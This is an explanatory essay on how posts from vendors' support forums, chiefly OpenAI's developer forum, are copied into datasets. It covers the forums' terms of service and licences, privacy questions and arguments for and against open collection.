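# Collecting posts from vendors' support forums into datasets: terms, ethics and practice

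## How a vendor's support forum becomes a dataset

A vendor forum is a public discussion site that a company runs for people who use its products. Someone whose software will not install, or whose bill looks wrong, starts a thread, and other customers or sometimes an employee reply. Old threads stay online, so the next person with the same problem can find the answer through a search engine. After a few years, a busy forum holds a written record of how a product fails and what its users do about it. Companies that run such forums include OpenAI, for developers who build on its models, the company behind Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and some makers of factory automation equipment.

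The people who write on the forum are its posters, and the company that runs it is the operator. Collectors are third parties who copy these records in bulk and turn them into datasets, meaning tables that a program can read. They copy posts either through an interface that the site offers to programs or by scraping, which means automatically copying web pages or their underlying data in quantity. Operators commonly tell collectors what they want through the terms of service, which are the published conditions for using the site, and through robots.txt, a file on the website in which the operator asks automated visitors to stay away from some or all pages. Scrapers can ignore this request.

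Collectors may want to find product faults, study how developers work, or gather text to train models. *Disentangling Threads* (2026) interviewed 21 researchers about analysing forum threads with language models, and spotting common pain points was among the uses they named most often. Support threads suit this well because posters include so much detail, which is as useful to collectors as to the people answering. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) examined 895 discussions on the forum of Seqera, a company whose users run scientific data pipelines. Only about half drew any reply. Requests that included commands, configuration snippets or error logs were easier to diagnose.

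Collectors copied OpenAI's developer forum at least three times in 2024, which makes it the easiest place to see the process from start to finish. The forum's users have changed a lot. *Complete and Ongoing History of the OpenAI Developer Community*, a thread that members started after the forum passed one million accounts, is a rough guide because the forum's own AI bot wrote most of it from public posts. It describes a small group of early GPT-3 developers in 2021, with OpenAI staff answering questions themselves. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, students, writers and people with account trouble arrived and treated the forum as customer support, and volunteers answered most of them.

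*Voices from the Frontier* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2024) breaks down 169,928 posts by the account's trust level, a rank the forum software assigns according to participation. The 26,998 accounts on the lowest level wrote 37,156 posts, an average of fewer than two each. The 75 accounts on the highest level wrote 25,403, an average of about 340 each. A copy of this forum therefore holds a post or two from each of thousands of strangers and years of writing by a few dozen regulars. The two groups have different things at stake when someone else publishes the copy.

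### Julep's copy of the OpenAI forum

Julep builds an open-source platform for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. The company wanted to know what developers struggled with when they used OpenAI's products. In *Anatomy of OpenAI's Developer Community*, Julep explains that there was a lot to learn from OpenAI's mistakes and successes, and that it hoped to help others find the gaps that OpenAI could not or would not fix.

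The forum runs on Discourse, a widely used forum package that also ships with template terms of service. Discourse makes copying easy because adding ".json" to the address of any discussion returns it as structured plain text with labeled values, so a collector does not have to extract the text from a web page. Julep wrote a script that controlled a browser through Playwright, a browser automation tool, and saved everything in one file with one discussion per line. The write-up does not explain why the company used a full browser when a simple script can request the same addresses.

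Julep then split each discussion into its posts, so that each row of the table describes one post and repeats its discussion's title, tags and view count. The dataset covers the forum categories for the API (the interface through which programs call OpenAI's models), prompting, documentation, general community talk, and building custom versions of ChatGPT. It contains 97,033 posts by 21,419 users in 18,990 discussions, or about five posts per discussion. The posts date from 10 March 2021 to 27 February 2024.

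Julep added its own labels to the copied text. A language model tuned on Twitter messages marked each post as positive, neutral or negative. Another model computed three embeddings for each post, one suited to search, one to clustering and one to classification. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a program can search or group posts by meaning even when they share no words. Julep also sorted the posts into 256 narrow topics and 8 broad ones.

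The company uploaded the dataset to Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, on 4 March 2024, according to the commit history of Julep's *openai-community-posts*. The dataset card, the page that describes what a dataset holds and how its makers produced it, has the title *OpenAI Community Posts* and lists 34 fields. They include:

- the full text of the post, once as web markup and once as plain formatted text
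- the web address of the post and of its discussion
- the time of posting, the category and the tags
- counts of views, likes, replies and readers
- a marker for the accepted answer, if the thread has one
- the sentiment label with its confidence score, the topic labels and the three embeddings

Before publishing the dataset, Julep removed the column of usernames in its working copy and replaced each user's account number with a standard hash of it. This does little to hide users' identities, because each row also includes the address of the original post, which shows the username. The dataset card still describes the username column that Julep removed.

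Julep found that about 60% of posts were neutral in tone, 22% positive and 18.5% negative. The subcategory for API bugs was the most negative, at 38%, and the general community category was the most positive, because people go there to show off projects. Among topics about building with OpenAI's products, performance drew the most pointed complaints. Widely read threads containing negative posts dealt with API keys on free accounts, accounts that OpenAI had flagged for abuse, and getting a model to answer in a fixed format.

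These figures may be unreliable because Julep reports no check of the sentiment labels against human judgement. The top entry in its list of negative posts, for example, is only a mild quibble. In a thread for a popular cheat sheet on model settings, a poster remarked that the guide mentioned one setting only once. The post ranks first because the 113,139 views listed beside it are for the whole thread.

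### The academic studies of the same forum

A few months later Hou and colleagues, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, copied the forum to build a classification of developers' problems that other researchers could rely on. Their crawler first went through the forum's 17 categories and subcategories, using the same internal data addresses that the forum's pages use, and collected a list of every topic with 33 attributes for each. To check that nothing was missing, they also crawled the forum's "Latest", "Top" and "Hot" lists, and the totals matched. By 16 July 2024 they had 29,576 topics. They then built the address of each topic page from the list and extracted 169,928 posts. Each post had 52 attributes, including the username, the text, the number of readers and the author's trust level.

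The forum had too many topics to read by hand, so the researchers filtered them. They kept topics with activity in 2024 (12,440), then those still open (10,556), then those without an accepted answer (9,417), then those in categories where developers post about problems (9,301). From these they drew 886 topics at random, with separate samples for the API and ChatGPT, for custom GPTs, and for prompting.

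Two researchers read 30% of the sample together and worked out a set of categories. They then sorted the other 70% independently. Their agreement was 0.835 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The manual work took roughly 200 person-hours. The researchers set aside 169 topics as unrelated to developers' concerns and sorted the remaining 717 into 50 detailed categories.

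In the sample on the API and ChatGPT, 49.5% of topics were about faults in the API itself, such as error messages, rate limits and long delays. Another 26.5% were about functions like image generation or speech recognition, 18.5% about the quality of the models' answers, and 5.5% about security, privacy and bias. People building custom GPTs had trouble getting them to follow instructions and to connect to outside services. In the prompting sample, 47.2% of topics were about writing and refining prompts.

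The complaints are good evidence of what kinds of problem existed, but weaker evidence of how common each one was. The filters had removed every topic with an accepted answer, which would have excluded most problems that someone could solve quickly. The complaints are also dated. They concern GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and several are about plugins, which OpenAI had already withdrawn when the paper came out.

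In *An Empirical Study on Challenges for LLM Application Developers*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2024) crawled 29,057 questions and sorted a sample of 2,364 into 26 kinds of challenge. They found that 54% of questions drew fewer than three replies and only 8.98% had an accepted answer. They took this as a sign that the questions were hard. But the low rate of accepted answers may be due as much to habit, since someone whose problem goes away has little reason to come back and mark the reply that fixed it.

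Chen and colleagues also gathered the usernames and registration dates of 722,389 users. Julep had counted 21,419 people who had written anything in the categories it copied, so most of those accounts probably belonged to people who had posted little or nothing. The study used the records to chart how many new users joined every three months, which required only the dates. The team shared the posts it collected on GitHub.

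### Other vendors' forums since 2025

Forum mining has since moved to other companies, and Cursor's forum has drawn particular attention. For *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2026) wrote a crawler that paged through five sections of the forum and fetched every thread in full. They stored 14,714 opening posts and 51,965 comments from August 2023 to November 2025, and kept the author, text and time of each comment. They used a language model, GPT-5 mini, for most of the labelling, and agreed with 81% of the 1,000 sentiment labels they checked by hand.

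Xue and colleagues found 44.7% of the opening posts negative and 17.8% positive. Posts about crashes and corrupted settings were 98% negative, and those about slow or stuck responses 94%. As the product grew, the most-read negative threads shifted from installing the editor and logging in to missing or weak features in late 2024, pricing in the third quarter of 2025, and reliability after that. They put their dataset and code online.

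Xue and colleagues' 44.7% and Julep's 18.5% do not show that Cursor's customers are much angrier than OpenAI's. Julep labelled every post, including replies, which are often just answers or thank-yous. Xue and colleagues labelled only the posts that open a thread, and they counted any demand for a fix as negative.

Other projects have used forums to find faults that a vendor could easily overlook. Haque and Csallner (2026), in *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools*, searched the public channels of five AI coding tools for reports from blind, low-vision and colour-blind users. They found 380 candidate threads on Cursor's forum, and three language models all judged that 87 of these described a real accessibility barrier. A manual check of 50 unanimous cases from across the five tools confirmed 47. The largest group of complaints on Cursor's forum was about text size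 and layout, often because users could not enlarge the chat panel without zooming the whole application. This kind of work is probably the best public-interest argument for copying support forums.

Where people post shapes what a collector finds. Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues (2026), in *How Developers Discuss Generative AI*, retrieved 43,806 reports that mentioned AI from the public issue tracker of Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. A tracker is for reporting faults and differs from a forum, though the two overlap. In the sample they checked by hand, 49.1% of the reports that were really about AI concerned bugs, and only 2.4% concerned models making things up. The low second figure does not mean users had stopped caring about made-up answers, because people go to a tracker when something breaks. Evidence from other AI companies' forums is thinner, although *When Models Meet Users* (2026)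 cites an earlier analysis of Hugging Face's forum that sorted the difficulties of reusing models into 17 kinds.

Some forum datasets are made to train models, and the clearest example comes from industrial products. In *User eXperience Perception Insights Dataset (UXPID)*, Kulyabin, Joosten and colleagues (2025), most of them at Siemens, took 7,130 threads from a company-run forum about automation equipment. A language model extracted each thread's problem, severity and mood from the original text, then lightly reworded every comment and replaced names, companies, products and links with placeholders. Pattern-matching software looked for leftover email addresses and phone numbers, and people reviewed a sample. The team published the reworded text for training other models and withheld the forum's name to make it harder to trace a comment back to its writer. Unlike Julep, they did not keep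 the exact wording, so nobody can check the published text against the source.

### What the copying leaves open

Julep said it collected the posts partly because the forum was active and the data was easy to download. Its write-up doesn't mention asking OpenAI for permission. Hou and colleagues don't discuss the forum's terms, nor do Xue and colleagues discuss the terms of Cursor's forum. People who disagree about these datasets argue first over whether a collector needs the operator's permission, and whether published terms or a robots.txt file can withhold it.

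More than 21,000 people wrote the posts, and the published table reproduces their words in full. They may have rights in that text whether or not the operator objects to the copying. They may also have an interest in not being found. A question about a billing dispute or a leaked password exposes its author more in a file that anyone can sort by author than in a help thread.

More than a year after the upload, the file listing for Julep's *openai-community-posts* showed that the data was still online and had not changed since March 2024. A poster who deleted a message from the forum that April would have removed it only from OpenAI's site, and Julep cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

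## What vendors' forum terms allow and forbid

Forum terms involve three permissions that people often treat as one. A poster gives the operator a licence (permission under copyright law) to store the post and show it to others. The operator gives visitors permission to use the site, on conditions that may include a ban on scripts. The poster may also give the public a licence to reuse the text, although some forums never ask for one.

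These permissions come from different people, so having one does not supply another. An operator can allow a collector to run a crawler, but the posts still belong to the people who wrote them. If posters have put their answers under an open licence, anyone can republish those answers on the licence's conditions, but the operator can still object to a script that sends its server thousands of requests. Going by permissions alone, Julep had two parties to ask: OpenAI about the script, and the posters about publishing their words. Whether the law required it to ask either of them is a separate question, which depends partly on the exact wording of the terms.

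### The Discourse template

CDCK, the company behind Discourse, supplies a set of terms with the software. Forum operators complete the terms by filling in a few blanks, such as their name, address and governing law. CDCK introduced a version rewritten by its lawyer in Discourse's *Updated Terms of Service Template*. It doesn't promise that the terms suit any particular forum, and it tells operators to change or replace them as they see fit. Some operators change very little. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that promotes open-source software, copied the template's clauses on accounts and content almost word for word into its *Terms of Service*, replacing "company" with "organization".

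Under the template, posters keep ownership of their posts and decide what permission to give other people. They give the operator at least a licence to "copy, publish, and analyze" their posts, so that the operator can provide the posts to other forum users.

The licence does not let the company pass its permission on to others. A company that made a deal with a collector could therefore lift its own ban on scripts, but would struggle to show that it could also license the posts. When a poster or the company removes a post, the licence ends once the last copy is gone from the company's backups, caches and other systems. This does not affect copies elsewhere. The template warns posters that people who receive their posts may break whatever licence the poster chose, and that the company will not be liable if they do.

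"Analyze" is the vaguest of the three verbs. An operator would probably rely on it to justify training a support chatbot on its own forum. A poster could answer that the licence exists to provide posts to other users, not to train models. The template does not mention AI training, so the wording supports either reading.

The conditions for visitors are stricter. Several of them affect collectors directly:

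- no automating access to the forum, and no monitoring it, with a crawler, a browser add-on or another program that is not a web browser
- no gathering of addresses or other personal data for commercial mailing lists or databases
- no trade in usernames or other unique identifiers
- no getting around security or access restrictions
- no unreasonable volume of requests
- no encouraging or helping anyone else to break the terms

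The ban on automation exempts only operators of publicly available search engines, who may crawl the forum to index it.

The clause bans automated access whatever its purpose, so it applies equally to a data broker and to a researcher looking for accessibility faults, as Haque and Csallner did on Cursor's forum. Copying threads by hand, however many, would not break this rule. Julep's method, which uses Playwright to drive an ordinary web browser, would most likely be banned on a forum with these terms. The clause lists programs that are "not a web browser", but it opens with a general ban on automating access, and the list reads like a set of examples.

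The ban on monitoring makes it harder to respect deletions. A collector has to check the forum regularly to see which posts have gone, and the template forbids doing this with a script unless the operator agrees. The template also forbids visitors from using programs to read the forum, even though the software makes this easy through ".json" addresses, which the template does not mention.

The template lets an operator respond by suspending an account or writing to a person to tell them to stay away. Most disputes go to arbitration, but requests for a court order and claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, can go to court. Users also promise to cover the operator's costs if their own breach leads somebody else to sue it. As written, these terms might require a collector who had agreed to them to pay if a poster sued the operator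 over a scraped dataset.

### When posts carried a Creative Commons licence

*Who owns the content you post on a forum*, an early design discussion, shows that Discourse's developers originally planned to let each forum operator choose who could republish posts: only the author, the author and the operator, or anybody. The author kept the copyright under all three options. The developers took about 90% of their draft terms from WordPress.com, which had invited other sites to reuse its terms, and no lawyer had reviewed the result as a whole.

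The original plan was to make the operator's option the default because it was the most common arrangement on public forums. The draft gave the forum's operator a permanent licence to use, adapt and publish anything a member submitted, and to extend that licence to any third party. An operator with that clause could give its archive to an AI company without asking the posters again, but it was unclear whether the later template allowed this.

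A participant wondered whether forums had such licences because they wanted them or because the software came that way. Someone replied that they suspected the same and called the accepted standard "not healthy". The team instead made "Anybody" the default, using Creative Commons, a family of ready-made public licences. Another participant proposed letting posters choose a licence for each post, but the team rejected this as too complicated.

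Discourse's own sites used the Creative Commons licence BY-NC-SA 3.0. It lets people share and adapt the text if they credit the author, make no commercial use of it, and release adaptations under the same licence. It is less clear which licence came with the software, because the sample text in the discussion had no non-commercial condition. The best evidence for BY-NC-SA comes from the Rust programming language's forum, which used that licence for years. The maintainer who dealt with complaints about the licence concluded that it had apparently come with Discourse's default setup.

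Discourse's older default terms gave everyone a licence to reuse posts, with conditions. The newer ones give the public no licence unless the poster adds one. Discourse described the new terms as similar in substance to the old ones, which may be true for forum operators, but they are very different for anyone collecting posts.

The update also did not overwrite terms that an operator had already edited. Two forums on the same software can therefore have different rules, so a collector has to read each forum's terms. Posters may still not notice the licence. One person about to open a Discourse forum under BY-NC-SA worried that it would appear only in the terms of service, not on the threads.

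### The Rust forum's change of licence

The Rust forum is the clearest case of an operator changing what the public may do with posts, and of members arguing about the change, although Rust is an open-source project and not a vendor.

The change followed complaints about the non-commercial condition. In *Why is this forum using a non commercial licence*, a member pointed out that they could not reuse an answer on a blog that earned money, and that nobody could copy forum text into Wikipedia. Another member thought most reuse would count as fair use anyway, and a third was happy for a business to profit from their posts.

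The project then announced that posts made on or after 17 July 2020 would carry the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, two permissive licences that allow commercial use. Older posts stayed under BY-NC-SA 3.0. The project made the change mainly so that it could move text from forum threads into its formal design proposals, which already had the MIT and Apache licences.

The objections came in a second thread, *TOS updated to match RFCs and Rust repository*. One member argued that such broad permission was unusual for a discussion forum and would surprise people, since few remember terms they saw once at sign-up. Some would post code they could not or should not release. The member suggested that posters license only the operator, and only as far as needed to run the forum, and that the project ask the author whenever it wanted to reuse something. Discourse's rewritten template works in much the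 same way.

The maintainer raised the concerns with Mozilla, whose legal team had worked on the terms, and with Rust's core team. The licences stayed the same. His one proposed adjustment was that quotations from outside material would keep their original licence if the poster identified the source. Members who wanted different terms could state them in the post, or publish the text elsewhere and link to it.

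He also wrote that people should not post their employer's private code, because they probably do not own it and so cannot license it. This applies even more to vendors' support forums, where people regularly paste configuration files, error logs and snippets from work. A public licence covers only what the poster had the right to license, and a collector cannot easily tell which parts those are.

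Two posts in the same thread can have different licences if one was written before the cut-off date of 17 July 2020 and the other after it. A single licence label on a dataset of the whole forum would therefore be wrong for some rows.

### Which of OpenAI's terms reach its forum

OpenAI's *Guidelines* for its developer forum are short. OpenAI asks members to be friendly, search before posting and limit self-promotion. Members should not share API keys or personal information, and should take billing and login problems to the help center. The guidelines don't mention scraping, licences for posts or model training, but they ask members to review "all applicable policies" and state that people who use OpenAI's services agree to its policies. OpenAI's rules on scraping posts and training models on them therefore depend on whether its general terms apply to the forum.

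Those terms changed a few weeks before Julep collected its data. Until then one document covered everybody, and in it OpenAI (2023) barred people from using automated methods to extract data or output from its services, except through the API. OpenAI announced in *Terms of Use and Privacy Policy updates* that it would have separate terms for individuals and for businesses and developers from 31 January 2024. Another OpenAI help page dates the updated terms of use to 15 February. Both dates are earlier than the newest posts in Julep's dataset.

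Two documents were therefore in force when Julep finished collecting. OpenAI's terms of use for individuals (2024) defined its services to include "associated software applications and websites" and barred users from automatically or programmatically extracting data. Its *Business terms* (2023), dated 14 November 2023, covered developer services, documentation and websites, and said customers could not "use any method to extract data" except as the APIs permitted. The second rule was wider because it was not limited to automated methods.

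Neither document names the forum, and there are decent arguments on both sides about whether they cover it. The main argument that they do is based on their plain wording. OpenAI runs the forum to help developers use its products, which makes it a clear example of an associated website. The reference to applicable policies in the forum's guidelines also supports this reading.

The argument against is that the rest of the general terms fits a forum badly. Both documents divide content into "Input", which a user gives to the services, and "Output", which the services return. A forum post is a message to other people. If it counted as Input under the business terms, it would also count as confidential information, which is odd for a public post, although the terms exempt information that is already public. The drafters were almost certainly thinking about people who harvest answers from the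 models. OpenAI also writes separate terms when it wants to, and its *Terms & policies* lists documents on matters as specific as service credits and teachers' access.

The ban on extraction probably covers the forum, because the definitions are broad and OpenAI would not have listed its websites if it had wanted to exclude them. But a collector who read only the guidelines would have found no warning, and OpenAI could clarify the ban's scope in one sentence.

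The exception for the APIs is unlikely to help a collector. The business terms describe the APIs as OpenAI's interfaces for building its services into a customer's own product, but the ".json" addresses belong to the forum software. The services agreement that replaced the business terms is more open to argument. Its May 2025 text forbids extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services". If the forum is part of the services, a collector could claim that it permits downloads by offering structured data to anyone who requests it. That argument seems weak, but the older wording ruled it out.

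OpenAI kept the ban in its terms of use of December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024) and in the *Terms of Use* that took effect on 1 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have a separate version. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, an updated services agreement for businesses and developers also took effect on 1 January 2026.

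The rights that posters grant OpenAI are less clear than OpenAI's prohibitions. The guidelines contain no licence. The clearest provision is the feedback clause in the terms of use, which lets OpenAI use people's comments and suggestions without restriction or payment. That clause fits many of the posts, since the guidelines invite members to share feedback, but it gives no rights to third parties such as Julep.

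### Apple's two forums

Apple runs one forum for customers and another for developers, and takes a very broad licence on both. The agreement for its Support Communities (Apple, 2024) gives it a permanent, worldwide right to use, modify, translate, distribute and make derivative works from anything a member posts. Apple may also exercise the poster's publicity rights, which concern the commercial use of a person's identity. Deleting a post does not end the licence, whereas under the Discourse template it eventually would. The wording is probably broad enough for Apple to train its own models on the posts, although the agreement does not mention training.

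The agreement for Apple's Support Communities gives the public no licence, only a personal and limited "privilege" to use the site. It has no clause about scraping beyond a general rule against interfering with the site, but it also places all use of the site under the Apple Website Terms of Use. The forum's agreement takes precedence where the two conflict, but since it has no rule on crawlers, any such rule in the website terms would still apply. A collector who reads only the forum's agreement will therefore miss some of the conditions.

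Apple's developer forums have different terms. Under the agreement of 9 April 2026, members may use the forums only through their own accounts, and only after accepting Apple's general developer agreement. Apple also says in the forum agreement that posts will be publicly available. Read literally, the agreement forbids members to read public threads while signed out, though Apple presumably does not object to this.

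A member who ran a script while signed in would not break any rule that mentions scripts, but Apple could use vaguer clauses against that member. Apple provides the forums for technical discussion among developers and forbids members to exploit them "in any unauthorized way", such as by trespassing or burdening the network. Members also may not share confidential information from the closed sections, which are for discussing unreleased products.

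Both agreements, like OpenAI's guidelines, tell members to leave personal information out of their posts. The customer forum's agreement goes further on AI text by letting Apple remove posts written wholly or largely with generative tools. That would matter to a collector who wants human writing, but the agreement does not require Apple to remove such posts.

The table compares these terms with the Discourse template and with the terms of two forums that gave the public a licence, Rust's and Discourse's own. Rust's is a project forum, and the terms for Discourse's forum are the older ones described above.

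| Forum or template | Licence to the operator | Licence to the public | Rule on automated access | Rule on model training | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Support Communities | Permanent and very broad | None | None of its own; Apple's website terms also apply | None | 12 December 2024 |
| Apple Developer Forums | Permanent and very broad, including Apple's affiliates | None | No rule on scripts; access only through a member's account | None | 9 April 2026 |
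| OpenAI developer forum | None in the guidelines; general terms allow free use of feedback | None | None in the guidelines; general terms bar automatic extraction and probably apply | None on posts; general terms restrict use of model output | Guidelines undated; general terms 1 January 2026 |
| Discourse template, unedited | To copy, publish and analyze; ends after removal | None unless the poster adds one | Barred, except to index for a public search engine | None | Undated |
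| Discourse's own forum, older terms | Enough to show posts on the forum | BY-NC-SA 3.0 | Not part of the licence choice | None in the licence choice | Before the rewritten template |
| Rust users' forum | Same as the public | MIT and Apache 2.0; BY-NC-SA 3.0 for older posts | Not part of the 2020 change | None in the 2020 change | 17 July 2020 |

### Training models on forum posts

None of the clauses in the table deals directly with training a model on forum posts. The closest is OpenAI's ban on using "Output" to develop models that compete with its own. Forum users constantly paste in answers from ChatGPT, but answers in other people's posts seem to fall outside the 2023 version of the rule, because that year's business terms did not count a response generated for another user as the customer's own output.

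Operators who want to keep posts out of training data have few good options in their terms. They can ban crawlers, but this also blocks people who crawl for other purposes. A more restrictive licence is another option, but a participant in a Discourse thread on AI training warned that too many limits could make it difficult or impossible to move a forum to new software. The participant added that the operator also needs some lasting permission, or members who leave could insist that all their posts go with them.

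A ban on crawlers also covers only the people who visit the forum. Someone who downloads Julep's table from Hugging Face never sends a request to OpenAI's site, so a rule about extracting data from that site hardly applies to them. The posters own the text wherever the copy came from. If a collector breaks the operator's rules once and publishes the result, the operator's conditions may no longer apply to the people who use the data. Any remaining limits will come mostly from the posters' rights and whatever licence the collector attached.

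## The case for treating public posts as open to collection

Supporters of open collection think collectors don't need permission to copy a public forum, because the operator has already opened its pages to anyone with a browser. The best-known supporters include the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US non-profit that campaigns for civil liberties online, and Techdirt, a technology policy blog. They mostly write about LinkedIn, Reddit and the web in general, so their arguments need some adapting to vendor forums.

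EFF (2018) describes scraping as automated web browsing and argues that a scraper can do only what a person with a browser can. When someone opens a thread, the forum's server sends their computer a copy of the page. A script requests and receives the same copy, but faster and more often. EFF also cites the law professor Orin Kerr, who says that putting information on the web and then barring certain visitors from it is like publishing a newspaper and telling some people not to read it.

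The comparison works well for access but not for republication. Someone who buys a newspaper may read every page but may not reprint the whole issue, and what Julep did was closer to reprinting.

EFF also points to the uses of automated access. The San Francisco Chronicle scraped Airbnb listings to assess their effect on the city's rental market, and ProPublica used scraping to show that Amazon's pricing algorithm hid the best deals from customers. EFF (2026) adds security research, the Internet Archive's historical copies of websites, price comparison and accessibility tools for disabled people. Operators' rules, like the ban on automation in the Discourse template, often don't distinguish these uses from the ones that cause trouble. EFF (2026) opposes new technical standards for signalling or enforcing site owners' wishes, arguing that such standards would give site owners "veto power over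 a wide range of important uses".

If vendors could veto collection, research on OpenAI's forum could have suffered considerably. *Developer Challenges on Large Language Models* (2024) used 26,474 posts from the forum, alongside 8,593 from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Hou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also crawled the forum that year. Readers who distrust one team's categories can compare them with another's, which would be harder if OpenAI had chosen a single group to study its customers' complaints.

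EFF accepts that AI bots can slow a site down or knock it offline. In Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), Mike Masnick also calls concern about the load reasonable, but says there are often technical ways to deal with abuse and that "an open web must mean a programmable web of some sort". The load from one careful copy of a vendor forum is small. At one discussion per second, a script could request every discussion in Julep's dataset in a little over five hours.

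Site operators who object to scraping may also do it themselves. EFF noted that LinkedIn was using automated tools to gather public information about people while trying to stop a competitor from collecting public profiles. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, wrote that they had learned from OpenAI's example that anyone could scrape the entire internet. This is a fair reply to OpenAI, but not to the people whose posts are collected, since they haven't scraped anyone.

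### Evidence about the vendor's own products

The case for allowing collection is stronger for a vendor forum than for most sites, because many of the posts are about the company that runs the forum, and that company can delete them. Cory Doctorow, a writer and activist, defends scraping against a site's wishes in Pluralistic's *How To Think About Scraping*. One of his examples is Mario Zechner, an Austrian technologist who collected supermarkets' prices through their own data interfaces to show that the chains were colluding. Doctorow thinks Zechner should scrape the prices if the chains cut him off. Otherwise the chains could end the investigation by closing an interface.

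In July 2010, Consumer Reports, a US magazine that tests products, said it could not recommend the iPhone 4 because of an antenna problem. Customers posted the news on Apple's support forum, and moderators removed one discussion after another, according to CBS News' *How Apple Tried to Play Ministry of Truth on Its iPhone 4*. A blogger found six threads that still appeared in Google's results but no longer opened. People could still read copies of missing threads that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had stored. Apart from one remark in them that might have counted as a personal attack, CBS News saw no apparent reason for the removals except criticism of Apple.

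Apple's motive is less certain. Fortune (2010) reported that Apple was systematically deleting the threads, then added that Apple had stopped. Techdirt's *Apple Deletes Thread About Consumer Reports Not Recommending An iPhone* (2010) includes an update that some threads had returned and that a glitch might explain the episode. A reader commented on the article that Bing had since purged its copy. For a short time, the public could read some customers' posts only because a search engine had kept a copy. The Discourse template would let a search engine make that copy but forbid an archivist from using a script to make a more durable one.

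Forum posts can also show what a vendor could have known, and when. On 28 November 2017 a security researcher, Lemi Orhan Ergin, announced on Twitter that anyone could log in to Apple's macOS High Sierra as "root", the account with full control of the computer, by leaving the password empty. According to Ergin, eWeek reported, a post on Apple's developer forum had mentioned the flaw on 13 November and received no response. BGR traced the thread to June, when a user was trying to work out why an administrator account had turned into a standard one. The November post suggested what looks like the same trick as a fix. An outsider searching a copy of the forum might have recognised the flaw two weeks before Ergin's announcement, but so might an attacker.

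In November 2023, customers wrote on Google's support forum that files had vanished from Google Drive. The Star's *Some Google Drive users are reporting that their files have disappeared* (2023) described a thread whose author had lost everything added since May. 9to5Google's *Some Google Drive users report missing files* (2023) mentioned a spreadsheet, in use since 2016, that had lost all data entered since 2019.

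Google described a narrower problem in a statement that Keio University (2023) reproduced, saying the fault had affected a small subset of people using version 84 of its desktop program, and only changes that the program had not yet uploaded. That is hard to reconcile with a spreadsheet missing four years of data. The posters may have misunderstood what happened, or had a different problem, but without their posts the public would have had only Google's version.

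Reporters could cover these three episodes without a dataset by reading a few public threads, though in Apple's case they needed somebody else's copy. Research gives better evidence that bulk copying finds things ordinary reading misses.

Pathak, Hu and Zhang (2011), in *Bootstrapping Energy Debugging on Smartphones*, downloaded more than 1.2 million threads from four mobile device forums. They kept the 39,000 that contained words such as "battery" or "drain", used a program to group them by wording, and read the larger groups to label them. Operating system updates drew the largest share of complaints about battery drain, at 3,308 threads (19.5%), of which 802 concerned Apple's iOS. A single customer can hardly tell whether the phone, an app or an update is draining the battery, and the researchers noted that companies often pass such reports back and forth.

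The share for updates is partly due to one forum where developers tested their own modified versions of phone software. Three of the four forums were specific to a company or an operating system, but the vendors did not necessarily run them.

In an example from OpenAI's forum, Julep started with a complaint that a preview version of GPT-4 garbled the text it passed to other programs, and searched by embedding for similar posts. The results included a thread about garbled Chinese characters and another about the model failing to produce standard text encoding. The second thread's title did not mention other programs. A developer who suspects a fault in the model could use such a search to find others with the same problem.

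Many complaints on one subject do not prove that the product is at fault. In the Hacker News discussion, a maintainer of OpenAI's official Python package asked what problems people had with it. Julep pointed to about 900 posts and guessed that most were user errors, such as a missing API key. The maintainer wanted the feedback, so a vendor or its contractors may have reasons to welcome a copy of the forum. Haque and Csallner's accessibility reports from Cursor's forum are stronger evidence of faults, because the researchers checked a sample by hand.

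Vendors could respond to unrestricted copying by closing their forums. EFF thought it naive to expect this of LinkedIn, which depends on its members' profiles appearing in search results. Vendors have a similar reason to stay open, since public threads answer the next customer's question at little cost. Their reason is weaker, though, because a vendor could require a login and still help its own customers.

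### The consent argument on Hacker News

The consent argument came up bluntly in the 2024 Hacker News discussion of Julep's dataset, but it was about Discourse's optional AI plugin, which lets a forum's administrators score posts for mood and toxicity. One commenter objected to software guessing their mental state from their writing without an opt-in, and asked whether administrators might need consent. "I don't think there's anything left for you to consent" to after posting in public, someone answered, adding that a bot can guess whatever a human reader can.

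The argument is weaker for Julep's dataset than for the plugin in one respect. Forum members have a relationship with the forum's operator and may have agreed to terms that allow the analysis, but they had no relationship with Julep. But the plugin can do a member more direct harm. The objector worried that moderators would act on its labels without checking them, whereas nobody uses Julep's table to moderate the forum.

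The objector replied that parking a car on the street does not let other people do what they please with it. Leaving something in view does not permit every use of it, but copying a post, unlike taking a car, does not deprive the owner of the original. People may also look at a parked car, photograph it and count the others on the street, which is roughly what a researcher does with forum posts. A driver might reasonably object to a company that recorded every car on every street each night and published the list. That is a better comparison with Julep's table, and it makes the argument about scale rather than consent.

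The objector's other example was a blog article, which people cannot simply copy word for word. This is closer to a forum post, since both are text that somebody wrote and put online for strangers to read. The comparison is a reason not to publish complete posts, as Julep did, but a much weaker reason not to count them or report what they are about, which nobody would think a blogger could forbid.

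Unlike an essay, a support post is also usually written so that other people can use the answer. A poster who explains how to fix an error presumably expects strangers to copy the fix, but may not expect a company to publish everything they have written as a dataset.

"Public" therefore describes who can access a post, and settles little about what they may do with it. Masnick's argument against Reddit in Techdirt supports this distinction, though Reddit is a different kind of site. He points out that Reddit has a licence to its users' posts but does not own them, and so should not be able to sue over copyright. The same reasoning would stop most vendors from claiming to own their customers' posts, but it gives a collector no rights in them either. Copyright law determines whether a collector needs such rights.

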